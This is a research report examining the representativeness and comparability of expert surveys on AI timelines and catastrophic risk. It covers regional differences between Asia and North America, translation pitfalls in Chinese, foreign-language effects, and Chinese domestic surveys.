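Three explanations for missing Chinese experts are plausible but remain conjecture for AI risk surveys: employers may require permission to answer a foreign survey, people may find questions about AI and governments politically risky, and survey websites may be slow or blocked. Some researchers in China do take part in international risk studies under their own names. Saeri and colleagues' co-authors, many of whom served on the panel, include at least two researchers at Tsinghua University and two at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Any barrier is therefore not absolute, though people willing to be named may be unusual.

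Survey organisers hold records that could separate the three explanations:

| Suspected barrier | Pattern to look for among invitees in China |
|---|---|
| Blocked or slow website | Few open the questionnaire, but those who do finish as often as anyone else |
| Employer permission | The shortfall is much larger among company and government staff than among academics |
| Political sensitivity | People leave or skip questions when governments come up |

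The 2023 results already provide some evidence on the last row. Sensitive questions did not drive away many people who had started the survey. At least 90% of the people who saw each opinion question answered it, and the survey included a question about AI helping authoritarian rulers. Only 128 respondents failed to finish. Even if all of them had taken their first degrees in Asia, nearly nine in ten of the respondents from Asia would have finished. Sensitive questions could have put people off before they started, but the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients had little reason to be nervous apart from the sender being foreign.

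Stronger anonymity is the natural remedy for political risk and, to some extent, for employers' rules. AI Impacts promised everyone that it would anonymise the results, so its data can't be used to estimate how many people the promise persuaded to take part. Anonymity also makes representation harder to study. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about research priorities in AI reliability and security, was anonymous, so its organisers could not check whether respondents favoured their own research areas. If a panel hid its members' countries as well as their names, a similar check by country would be impossible. Recording the countries but publishing only merged totals would avoid this.

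If the survey website is blocked in China, the remedy is to host it there, probably with a Chinese partner institution. This could make the political problem worse if respondents think the partner can see their answers.

### How invited panels narrow

Researchers can get into a mass survey by publishing a paper, but an invited panel depends on the organisers knowing about them. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study of 24 AI risks through four channels: a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals; nominations by participants; professional networks; and a public self-nomination form. They could track only the first two channels, where 163 of 826 invitees (20%) took part. The other 109 panelists (40% of the panel) came through professional networks and the form.

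The team sought geographic diversity and reached 37 countries, but 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. That leaves about 57 people from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania combined.

When experts nominate further participants, inviting a balanced first group may not be enough to keep a panel balanced. Suppose the first group is half Western, Western experts name other Westerners 90% of the time, and non-Western experts name Westerners half the time (all three figures are invented). The first round of nominees is 70% Western, the second is 78%, and later rounds settle at 83%. The starting mix hardly matters after a few rounds, because the result depends on whom people know. Balanced first invitations therefore work only if the organisers also limit nominations by region or ask each participant to name someone from outside their own region.

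The definition of an expert can also narrow a panel. Panelists in the Delphi study needed either two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI lab, a safety organisation or a think tank, or three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk. Preprints counted if they were well circulated and showed "evidence of community uptake". These rules don't require English, but organisers who read only English will notice uptake mainly in English, and countries with few AI safety organisations have few people with two years' experience in one. A Vietnamese engineer with ten years' experience investigating failures in medical software might know more about some of the 24 risks than a junior analyst at a Washington think tank, but find it harder to qualify. Local partners could help by identifying equivalent jobs and publications.

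Selecting "leading researchers" can be just as restrictive. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers, and the institutions it names are Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Six of these are American, and Google DeepMind is based in Britain. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also build advanced models, are not on the list.

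Interviews and live meetings also require spoken English. Vael Gates, who interviewed AI researchers while a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, estimated that usually fewer than 5% of the NeurIPS and ICML authors contacted agreed to talk, and that the sample leaned towards friendly, sociable people with time to spare. An hour of conversation in a second language probably puts off more people than a written form does, although Gates's estimate doesn't compare the two. Written discussion may be an alternative. Panelists in the Delphi study exchanged reasons in writing over three rounds between September and November 2025, which gave them time to read slowly or use a translator, and 79% completed every round.

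Panels that meet repeatedly can also lose members from a region after recruiting them. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and 84 replied. People whose first degree was from Asia made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't, so they replied at roughly half the rate of everyone else. The numbers are small, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the team accounted for other characteristics. A monthly panel such as LEAP would still benefit from tracking departures by region and replacing those who leave with people from the same region.

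The most direct remedy for a narrow network is to stratify invitations, which means setting a target for each group and inviting people accordingly. Two surveys tried this by subject, with mixed results. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) received 76 replies from 303 people, and the share of each field it reports was within four percentage points of its target. *Expert Survey* balanced its outreach across topics, but its 53 replies were not balanced. Its organisers suspect that people forwarding the survey to colleagues may have contributed.

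Organisers who stratify by country would have to allow for different response rates. To get thirty respondents, they would need to send 200 invitations at the 2023 survey's average response rate, and about 240 at the rate for Asia. At the Asian rate, a country with only fifty suitable experts would supply about six respondents, so organisers who want more would have to approach people there individually.

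## Do researchers educated in Asia give different forecasts from those educated in North America and Europe?

In surveys from 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than those who took it in North America. It is less clear whether they also think a catastrophe is more likely. In 2023, their typical answer was higher than other respondents' on a question about extinction, but the same on a question about "extremely bad" outcomes. Within each survey, people from every region answered the same questions in English, so differences in wording can't explain the gaps.

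### Dates for HLMI

In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents with first degrees from Asia gave an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 30 years. For those with first degrees from North America, the forecast was 74 years. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 years for the United States.

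The groups were small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In a regression that held gender, citations, seniority and question format constant, researchers educated in North America expected to wait about 2.9 times as long as those educated in Asia. The standard error implies a 95% interval of 1.9 to 4.3 times. Researchers educated in Europe fell in between, at about 1.7 times the Asian figure.

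The headline result was that Asians expected HLMI early, but the same regression could be described about as well as showing that North Americans expected it late. People with first degrees from the Middle East predicted waits about 20% shorter than Asians did. There were too few of them to show that this difference is real, but their forecasts were clearly closer to those of Asians than to those of North Americans.

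The gaps were smaller, and less consistent, when the team asked how many years it would take to automate particular jobs:

| Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All occupations | 104 | 131 | 169 |

Researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates than those educated in North America for every job, but the difference for truck drivers was only about five months. Those educated in Europe gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons and the earliest for AI researchers. Only 97 people answered the question about all occupations, so each regional figure in that row comes from a few dozen people at most.

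In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about an easier milestone, machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They report that people with Asian first degrees gave timelines 49% shorter than those with North American first degrees did. This percentage seems to come from reading a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage change. The coefficients in their table are −0.47 and −0.50, depending on the model, which convert to timelines 38% and 39% shorter.

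The 2019 result is also uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 60% shorter, and the team warns that none of its regression results would remain significant after correcting for the number of characteristics it tested. In the model with every predictor, the team describes the regional difference as non-significant in the text but marks it as significant in the table. On the same scale, the 2016 difference was 65%. The gap between Asia and North America may therefore have narrowed by 2019, but the two surveys' intervals overlap and their milestones differed.

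The 2019 finding would be weak evidence by itself, but Grace and colleagues found a significant difference in the same direction in both 2022 and 2023. They report the direction of the 2022 difference but not its size.

### Why the fall from 44 years to 11 is misleading

In 2023, people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 44-year gap in 2016, which was between Asia and North America, the region with the latest dates. The 2023 gap is between Asia and all other regions combined. Including Europeans makes the comparison group's date earlier and the gap smaller, so the two figures don't show that the gap shrank by three-quarters in seven years.

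Respondents overall also expected a shorter wait for HLMI in 2023 (24 years) than in 2016 (45 years). If every region had cut its forecast by the same proportion, the gap between regions would have roughly halved in years but stayed the same in relative terms.

A rough calculation can allow for both effects, if we assume that the overall date is a weighted average of the regional dates, which is only approximately true. In 2016, researchers educated in Asia made up 32% of the people in the regional comparison and gave a date 30 years away. The overall figure was 45 years, so everyone else must have averaged about 52 (0.32 × 30 + 0.68 × 52 ≈ 45). In 2023, the Asian share was 39% and the gap between the two groups was 11 years, which gives about 17 years for researchers educated in Asia and 28 for everyone else.

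| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 45 years | 24 years |
| Asia | 30 years | about 17 years |
| Everyone else | about 52 years | about 28 years |
| Gap | about 22 years | 11 years |
| Asian wait as a share of everyone else's | 58% | 61% |

The gap in years between Asian respondents and everyone else halved from 2016 to 2023, but the proportional gap hardly changed. The 2016 figures are less reliable because they include only 68 Asian respondents, compared with 624 in 2023. The surveys may also have classified the Middle East differently, which would move some people with short timelines from one group to the other.

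In the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the overall date for HLMI was 2042, according to Portfolio, or 18 years away. If Asian respondents still expected to wait about 60% as long as everyone else, the gap would be about 8 years, so a gap of that size would not be a sign that the regions were converging.

The 11-year gap between the groups has a modest effect on a panel's overall forecast. Raising or lowering Asia's share by ten percentage points would move the 2023 forecast by about one year, and leaving out everyone with an Asian first degree would move it from 2047 to about 2051. The question's format had a larger effect. Respondents asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. The organisers assigned the formats at random, so this 17-year difference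 can't be due to who the respondents were.

### Extinction and "extremely bad" outcomes

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in two ways, and the regional medians seem to conflict:

| Median probability, 2023 | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
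| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe) |

Respondents educated in Asia appear a little more optimistic than the rest in the first five rows, but twice as worried about extinction in the last row.

The first five rows come from a question that asked respondents to assume HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes. The extinction question was separate, did not assume HLMI, and also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Respondents who expect people to survive under the permanent control of machines might count that as disempowerment in the extinction question but as merely "on balance bad" in the other. If many Asian respondents did this, their median for "on balance bad" should be high, but it is the lowest in the table.

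Rounding is a better explanation. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can double a median. The 2023 survey contains an example unrelated to region. The organisers randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. On the general version, 47% of people answered 10% or more, and the median was 5%. On the version about humans failing to control AI, 51% answered 10% or more, so the median was at least 10%.

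Regional medians could differ for the same reason. In this invented example, Asian respondents are slightly more worried than North Americans on both questions, by about the same amount:

| | Asia: share answering 10% or more | Asia: median | North America: share answering 10% or more | North America: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome | 42% | 5% | 36% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 52% | 10% | 46% | 5% |

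The difference is six percentage points in both rows, but the medians differ only in the second. Among real respondents of all regions, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and between 41% and 51% gave extinction at least that chance, depending on the question. The extinction questions were therefore closer to the point where half of respondents answer 10% or more and the median reaches 10%.

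Grace and colleagues give no group sizes or intervals for the regional extinction medians. If the 1,321 people who answered the general version had the same regional mix as the HLMI comparison, about 510 had Asian first degrees and 340 had North American ones. In groups that size, a difference of up to about seven points in the share answering 10% or more could easily arise by chance. The medians of 10% and 5% are compatible with no real difference or with one considerably larger than in the example, so they are poor evidence that researchers educated in Asia are twice as worried.

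It is safer to conclude only that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. Grace and colleagues cite the similarity of answers across regions as evidence for this claim, which holds on either question because no regional median is below 5%.

### Possible explanations

If earlier timelines made people more worried by leaving less time to prepare, the two groups should also differ on the question that assumes HLMI, but their medians for extremely bad outcomes are equal there. Changes over time don't clearly support this explanation either. Between 2022 and 2023, the overall date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, while the median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. In the next survey, the date moved five years closer, and Portfolio reports that the median on the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%.

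Age explains little of the regional gap in forecast dates. Asian respondents may well be younger than the rest, but younger researchers don't appear to give different dates. The large regional difference remained in the 2016 regression after controlling for seniority. Years since a first degree had no significant effect on dates in the 2019 survey, nor did time in the field in the 2023 survey. Age may matter slightly more for forecasts of catastrophe. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

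Researchers' subfields could explain part of the 11-year regional gap in 2023, but probably not the 44-year gap in 2016. Grace and colleagues compared their median date of 2057 with another survey, in which AI experts gave 2061 and roboticists 2065. The dates for these broad fields span only eight years. A fair test would compare Asian and North American researchers within the same subfield.

Cultural attitudes to technology are a popular explanation but the hardest to test, because none of these surveys measured them directly. General enthusiasm for technology would fit Asians' earlier dates and higher probability of extremely good outcomes. It fits poorly with their median for extinction, which was also the highest of any group, if that difference is real. It also doesn't explain why Asians and North Americans gave similar forecasts for truck drivers, or why Europeans gave an earlier date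 than Asians for automating AI research.

The 2019 survey provides indirect evidence that optimism does not explain the short Asian timelines. In their fullest model, Zhang and colleagues held constant how good or bad each person expected the effects of human-level AI to be. The regional difference should have shrunk if optimism were the reason, but the coefficient barely changed, from −0.47 to −0.50. The same model held familiarity with AI safety constant, so exposure to that debate is not an obvious explanation either. Culture could still matter in ways that these two measures miss.

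Selection into English-language venues might exaggerate the gap or hide part of it. Perhaps a student in Hanoi needs more ambition to publish at a leading conference than a student at Stanford does, and perhaps ambitious people expect faster progress. Typical Vietnamese researchers' forecasts would then be closer to North Americans' than the survey suggests. But people who publish internationally may adopt their foreign colleagues' views, in which case the forecasts of researchers who publish only in domestic venues could differ more from North Americans' than the survey suggests. The AI Impacts data can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they include nobody who publishes only in domestic venues.

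Emigration causes a similar problem inside the sample. Suppose half of the people with Asian first degrees in the 2023 survey had left Asia (an invented share). An average gap of 11 years could then mean that those still in Asia gave dates 17 years earlier than everyone else and the emigrants gave dates 5 years earlier, or the reverse. A panel of researchers working in Asia might therefore give much earlier dates than the published gap implies, or dates close to everyone else's.

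### What "Asia" covers

All of these comparisons treat Asia as one place, though its countries have very different politics, incomes and AI industries. China supplied the most Asian respondents in 2016, but short timelines seem to have been common among Indian and other Asian respondents as well. If the 36 people from China averaged 28 years and all 68 Asians averaged 30, the other 32 people, most of whom had studied in India, must have averaged about 32 years. An explanation that depends on Chinese industrial policy or Chinese media would not account for their forecasts.

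That calculation is based on 32 people and treats the aggregate dates as averages. It also can't separate India from the rest of Asia, which had a dozen respondents, too few to show whether, for example, Japanese researchers answer like Chinese or Indian ones.

### What the public data could settle

Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised answers to the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has done the same for 2022. In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code. If the files include region of first degree, an analyst could calculate the gap between Asia and North America for both years, with uncertainty intervals. This would replace the rough like-for-like comparison with an exact one for those years. Controlling for subfield and seniority would directly test two of the explanations. If the files also include country of first degree, the 2023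 sample is probably large enough to separate China from India.

The extinction puzzle is just as easy to investigate. The analyst would need the share of respondents in each region who answered 10% or more to each version of the question, and the number of people in each group. Everyone also received the question about HLMI's outcomes, so the analyst could check whether the Asian respondents who gave extinction 10% gave "extremely bad" 5%. If many did, they understood the two questions differently, but if few did, rounding is the likelier explanation.

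The published subgroup tables need checking, including the one that gives the regional medians for HLMI's outcomes. That table also gives a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome among people who had "thought more". In another table, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, so their median must be above 10%. At least one of the tables is wrong unless they define the group differently.

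## Does the language of a survey change the answers?

Regional differences in the AI Impacts surveys might arise because people from different countries use probabilities and rating scales differently, or because people reason differently in a second language. Mistranslation can't explain them, since everyone seems to have answered in English. It becomes a risk when organisers translate a survey, for example into Chinese, to reach experts they have missed, and it probably matters most for questions about AI safety and governance. Reading English as a second language probably has little effect on forecast dates, though it might lower estimates of extinction risk.

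### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), argues that this causes engineering mistakes. Safety engineers ask whether a system will harm the people around it, and security engineers ask whether an attacker will harm the system. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to put more emphasis on crime and national security, but the usual Chinese translation uses *anquan* for both names.

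In one of Zhao's examples, a team argues that its self-driving car is safe because the car has a countermeasure for every known hazard. But an attacker could install a software update that changes how the car perceives its surroundings. Reviewers who read only about an "*anquan* problem" may ask for a longer list of hazards without asking how the car checks that updates are genuine.

Survey questions can be misunderstood in the same way. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents said that society should prioritise AI safety research more. If a Chinese survey about AI *anquan* research also got 70%, the two groups would appear to agree, even if many Chinese respondents were thinking of hacking or leaks of personal data. Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, not at improving its capabilities, and gave several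 examples. The examples would be especially important in Chinese, because the definition alone covers every kind of risk.

Chinese respondents could also have political content in mind when they read *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". The word appears twice in the Chinese title of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a draft national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation. The American translators rendered it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". They note that the draft mostly aims to stop AI from generating content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has "safety" in its English title and "security" in its first principle. Decoding China, a guide to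 Chinese political terms, quotes a 2015 law that defines state security partly as the absence of threats to the state's power to govern.

Sources disagree about how much the Chinese term *anquan* overlaps with the English term "safety". In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* and released it in English as a pledge on AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading the pledge as proof that Chinese and Western companies share worries. It also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to use *anquan* for existential risks as well. The term can therefore include human extinction, but a respondent who reads it may not think of that.

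People sometimes use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably in English too, as Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) point out in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*.

Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word for protecting people and premises, for security. Zhao concedes that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term and that laws and standards have fixed the older usage. Few respondents would know the new convention yet, so a survey team would do better to describe the risk it has in mind, such as "accidents caused by an AI system's own faults" or "attacks on AI systems". Questions about dates or the probability of extinction can avoid both terms.

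### AGI, alignment and existential risk

Other standard terms also have Chinese versions that a respondent could misread:

| English term | Chinese candidate | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) | General-purpose AI, including today's chatbots |
| Alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) | *duiqi* (对齐) | Lining things up, as in page layout |
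| Existential risk | *cunzai fengxian* (存在风险) | "Risks exist" |
| Existential risk | *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险) | A threat to the survival of a person or company |

Machine learning researchers in China will recognise *duiqi* ("alignment") as a technical term, but lawyers and economists on a mixed panel may not. Misreading other terms could make estimates badly wrong. Someone who thinks AGI includes chatbots will say it has already arrived, and someone who reads "existential risk" as "risks exist" could reasonably answer 100%.

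Describing the outcome ("every human dies") avoids most of these problems, but translators must word the description just as carefully. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in terms of every *task*, but asked some respondents about every *occupation*. The forecast year for a 50% chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for occupations. The questions also differed in other ways, so the choice of noun may not account for all 69 years of the gap. A translator could easily lose the distinction, because the everyday Chinese word *gongzuo* (工作) can mean work, a job or a task.

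### Do people from different countries use probabilities differently?

Psychologists have compared probability judgments across countries since the 1970s. They typically ask people to choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and to state how likely their choice is to be right, from 50% to 100%. Someone who is 90% sure on average but right only 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. George Wright, Lawrence Phillips and colleagues found that British students' probabilities matched their accuracy better than those of students in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Indonesia. Frank Yates, Ju-Whei Lee and colleagues found more overconfidence among Chinese than American respondents but did not find the same pattern in Japan, so the results do not show a general difference between Asia and the West.

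Overconfidence is a poor explanation for the regional gaps in the AI surveys. An overconfident forecaster would put the dates for a 10% and a 90% chance of HLMI too close together, but would have no reason to give an earlier date for a 50% chance. An overconfident person who thinks extinction unlikely should give a probability closer to zero, but respondents educated in Asia had a higher median than North Americans. General-knowledge quizzes may also be a poor guide to how researchers forecast their own field. Half of the respondents in the 2023 survey gave dates for 10%, 50% and 90%, so an analyst could check for overconfidence directly by comparing the number of years between the 10% and 90% dates in each region.

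Answers on rating scales also depend on what survey researchers call response style. Some people avoid the ends of a scale and others favour them, whatever the question, and these habits can vary between countries. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, from "no concern" to "extreme concern", and reported the combined share for "substantial" and "extreme". Combining the top two answers reduces the effect of response style, because the share still includes respondents who choose "substantial" to avoid the extreme. For other questions they attached numbers to the words, such as "unlikely (10-40%)", which leaves less room for interpretation in any language.

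The way a question presents probabilities can affect answers far more than any plausible cultural habit. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events. If a translation added or dropped such examples, it could create huge differences between countries' answers.

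### Impossible answers in the 2023 survey

Half of the respondents in 2023 gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within certain periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. The probabilities shouldn't fall as the period gets longer, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. But 206 of the 2,752 people whose answers the team checked (7.5%) gave falling probabilities at least once, and the team dropped those 555 answers. A later passage in the paper gives the number of participants as 196 instead of 206.

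Some of them had probably misread "within 20 years" as "between 10 and 20 years from now" and divided 100% among the periods. The team suspected this and dropped another 117 answers that added up to 100%, but only from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. A respondent who misread every question but happened to give rising numbers would have stayed in the data:

| | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
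|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent writes | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Respondent means, in total by then | 20% | 50% | 100% |

This respondent expects a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, but the survey records it as 40.

If misreadings are more common among people who use English as a second language, they could distort regional comparisons. The paper doesn't break down the exclusions by region. People with Asian first degrees made up 39% of the HLMI comparison, which would be about 1,070 of the 2,752. About 7.5% of this group gave impossible answers if the 206 were spread evenly across regions, or 19% if all 206 were in this group. If the released data include the excluded answers, a difference between, say, 10% in Asia and 5% in North America would be easy to detect with groups this large.

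A higher rate of misreadings in Asia would not prove that English was the cause, since people who hurry also make mistakes. Comparing India, where most universities teach in English, with China would help separate the two explanations. Whatever the cause, misreadings like the one in the table make recorded dates too late. If they were more common among Asian respondents, the true gap in HLMI dates between Asia and North America would be larger than published.

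Only 2 to 22 people answered "I don't understand" on each scenario in the concern question, at most 1.6% of those asked. This is weak evidence that everyone understood, because people who misread a question usually don't know it.

### Reasoning in a second language

In *The Foreign-Language Effect*, Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) tested whether people make different decisions in a language they learned mainly in class. They randomly assigned participants who spoke the same two languages to use one or the other, so culture could not explain the results.

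In one experiment, 121 American students who knew Japanese chose between two medicines for a disease that would otherwise kill 600,000 people. One would certainly save 200,000, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In English, 77% chose the certain option when the question described lives saved, but only 47% did when it described the same outcomes as deaths. In Japanese, the wording made no significant difference. The result was similar for Koreans answering in English and for English speakers in Paris answering in French.

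To check whether the students had guessed because they didn't understand the foreign-language version, Keysar and colleagues gave 84 students a similar problem in Spanish, about saving jobs. About three-quarters chose the certain option under both descriptions, but only 14% did when the team made that option much worse, so they had clearly read the question. In another experiment, 54 students could repeatedly risk a dollar of their own on a favourable coin toss. They accepted 71% of the bets in Spanish and 54% in English, their native language. Keysar and colleagues think a foreign language weakens emotional reactions, including the fear of losing.

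*"Piensa" twice* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) replicated the effect on gains and losses as part of a set of studies with more than 700 participants. But across the literature, the average effect of using a foreign language is small and varies widely between experiments. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a paper on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis that found a very small effect when the dilemma involved direct contact with a victim and no significant effect otherwise. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* (Vives, Aparici and Costa, 2018) reports six studies that found no evidence that a foreign language changes two biases that don't depend on emotion. One is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype.

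*Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review, describes two findings closer to AI risk. Italians who read in English about hazards such as nuclear power and nanotechnology judged them less risky and more beneficial than those who read about them in Italian. German speakers were less prone to underestimate their chances of bad events and overestimate their chances of good ones when using English or French than when using German. According to the review, foreign-language effects tend to be absent when a task is emotionally neutral or mainly numerical.

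### Do results from students apply to AI researchers?

The Korean students in Keysar and colleagues' experiment rated their English at 4.4 out of 10. AI researchers who publish in English read and write it for a living, and many learned terms such as "alignment" in English first. They might find a questionnaire in their native language harder to follow than one in English. They also have more practice with numbers than most students. Both differences suggest that survey language affects these researchers' answers less, though no experiment has established how much less.

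The effect probably also depends on the question. Asking when AI will be able to fold laundry is unlikely to provoke much emotion in any language, but asking about human extinction might. The Italian result suggests that people would give lower probabilities of extinction when reading the question in a second language, which would not explain the higher Asian median. Most Europeans also read English as a second language, but their median for extinction was the same as North Americans'.

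### Making two versions of a question comparable

Keysar and colleagues used back-translation, in which a second translator translates the text back into the original language for comparison. This catches omissions and errors but can miss ambiguity. "AI safety" becomes AI *anquan* in Chinese, and a back-translator who knows the field will turn it into "AI safety" again, even if half of the respondents would read it as "AI security". In translation by committee, several translators work separately, then meet with a subject expert to compare drafts and agree on a text. They are more likely to notice that a word has two meanings, because they may have chosen different meanings.

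Cognitive interviews test a survey's wording on the kind of people who will take it. An interviewer asks them to think aloud or to explain the question in their own words. Grace and colleagues tested their new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students before the 2023 survey, and a team could do the same in each language of a survey.

Suppose a team wants a Chinese version of their question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One translator writes that humanity "permanently loses power", and another that it "permanently loses control of its own future". The review committee prefers the second, because the first could describe citizens losing power to a dictator. Translating this back into English shows that "severe" is missing, so the team restores it. In interviews, several researchers say that relying on AI for everyday decisions would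 fit this description. The team adds a sentence to both the Chinese and English versions to exclude this, so that both groups answer the same question.

After the survey, statisticians can test for measurement invariance, meaning that a question measures the same thing in both groups. The usual test needs several questions about one underlying attitude, such as worry about AI. It models each answer as:

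answer = τ + λ × worry + error

Here λ is how strongly the answer responds to worry, and τ is the answer expected from someone whose worry is zero on the model's scale. If λ is the same in both languages, analysts can compare how worry relates to other things, such as age. To compare average worry, they also need τ to be the same. If the Chinese wording of one question sounds milder, Chinese speakers will give higher or lower answers to it than equally worried English speakers, and that question's τ will stand out from the others. But if every question shifted equally, the shift would look like a real difference in worry. The test also can't assess a single question about the probability of catastrophe, because there are no other questions to compare it with.

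The best way to test whether language changes a single probability estimate is to randomly assign bilingual researchers to answer in English or Chinese, as Keysar and colleagues did with students. The five mass surveys of AI researchers described earlier can't provide this comparison, because everyone appears to have answered in English. Chinese-language surveys conducted in China can't provide it either, because their respondents differ from those in the English surveys in more than language.

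Such an experiment would need many people. With 200 in each language, a difference of less than about ten percentage points in the share who put the probability of extinction at 10% or more could plausibly be due to chance. Detecting a five-point difference would take roughly 770 or more people in each language, and the 2023 survey reached only about 1,070 people with first degrees from anywhere in Asia. The result would also apply only to bilingual researchers, but a Chinese version of the survey would mainly add people who don't read English comfortably.

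## What have surveys inside China found?

Surveys run inside China can reach people whom researchers in Berkeley or London would never invite. None of the three best-known ones asked for the probability of a catastrophe, so they don't show how likely Chinese experts think one is. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the answers of 1,032 people in 2021. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023) covers 566 people. Corvino and Li polled students at two universities for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). Of the three, the latest survey with separate results for AI specialists dates from April 2023, though later ones may exist in Chinese.

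### The 2021 survey on strong AI

Yi Zeng works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He and Kang Sun defined strong AI as AI that matches humans at everything they can do or surpasses them. They posted a 13-question survey online, and their team shared the link on the messaging app WeChat, including in groups of friends. Anyone could answer anonymously and skip questions. The team also invited 63 people with honours such as fellowships, through four Chinese AI and computing organisations.

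About 29% of respondents worked in AI, roughly 146 as scholars and 152 in technology development. The rest were other scientists, humanities scholars and people in other professions. Because the link was public, the survey has no response rate, and people already interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer.

| | All respondents | AI scholars and developers | People with honours |
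|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI can be achieved | Most | Over 76% | 81% |
| It should be developed | 77% | Above 64% | 79% |
| It poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | Lower than in other fields | 72% |

Zeng and Sun don't state in their text what share of AI specialists saw an existential risk, but it was probably a majority. If it was less than half, at least 76% of everyone else must have said yes to produce the overall 68%. That would be a gap of at least 26 points, and Zeng and Sun describe only a relative difference. The 72% among people with honours isn't firmer evidence of expert opinion, because a four-point difference in a group of about 60 could easily be due to chance.

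If everyone answered all the questions, at least 45% of respondents said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that people should develop it, and at least 37% saw an existential risk but also thought strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans. Many of them may have considered the risk small or manageable.

The most popular date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun report that 89% of respondents, and 88% of AI specialists, chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. This is the share who chose any date at all, but Corvino and Li mistakenly describe it as around 90% expecting strong AI only after 2120. Zeng and Sun mistakenly compare their 89% with the years 2109 and 2118 from an international survey, and suggest that Chinese scholars expect a later arrival. Those were the years by which AI experts and roboticists saw a 90% chance of human-level AI, not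 the percentage of people who named a date. The Chinese results therefore don't contradict the early dates that researchers educated in Asia gave in the AI Impacts surveys.

The answers also date from more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when only about three of the people with honours expected AI to reach human-level autonomy by 2030.

### Large-model developers and the proposed pause

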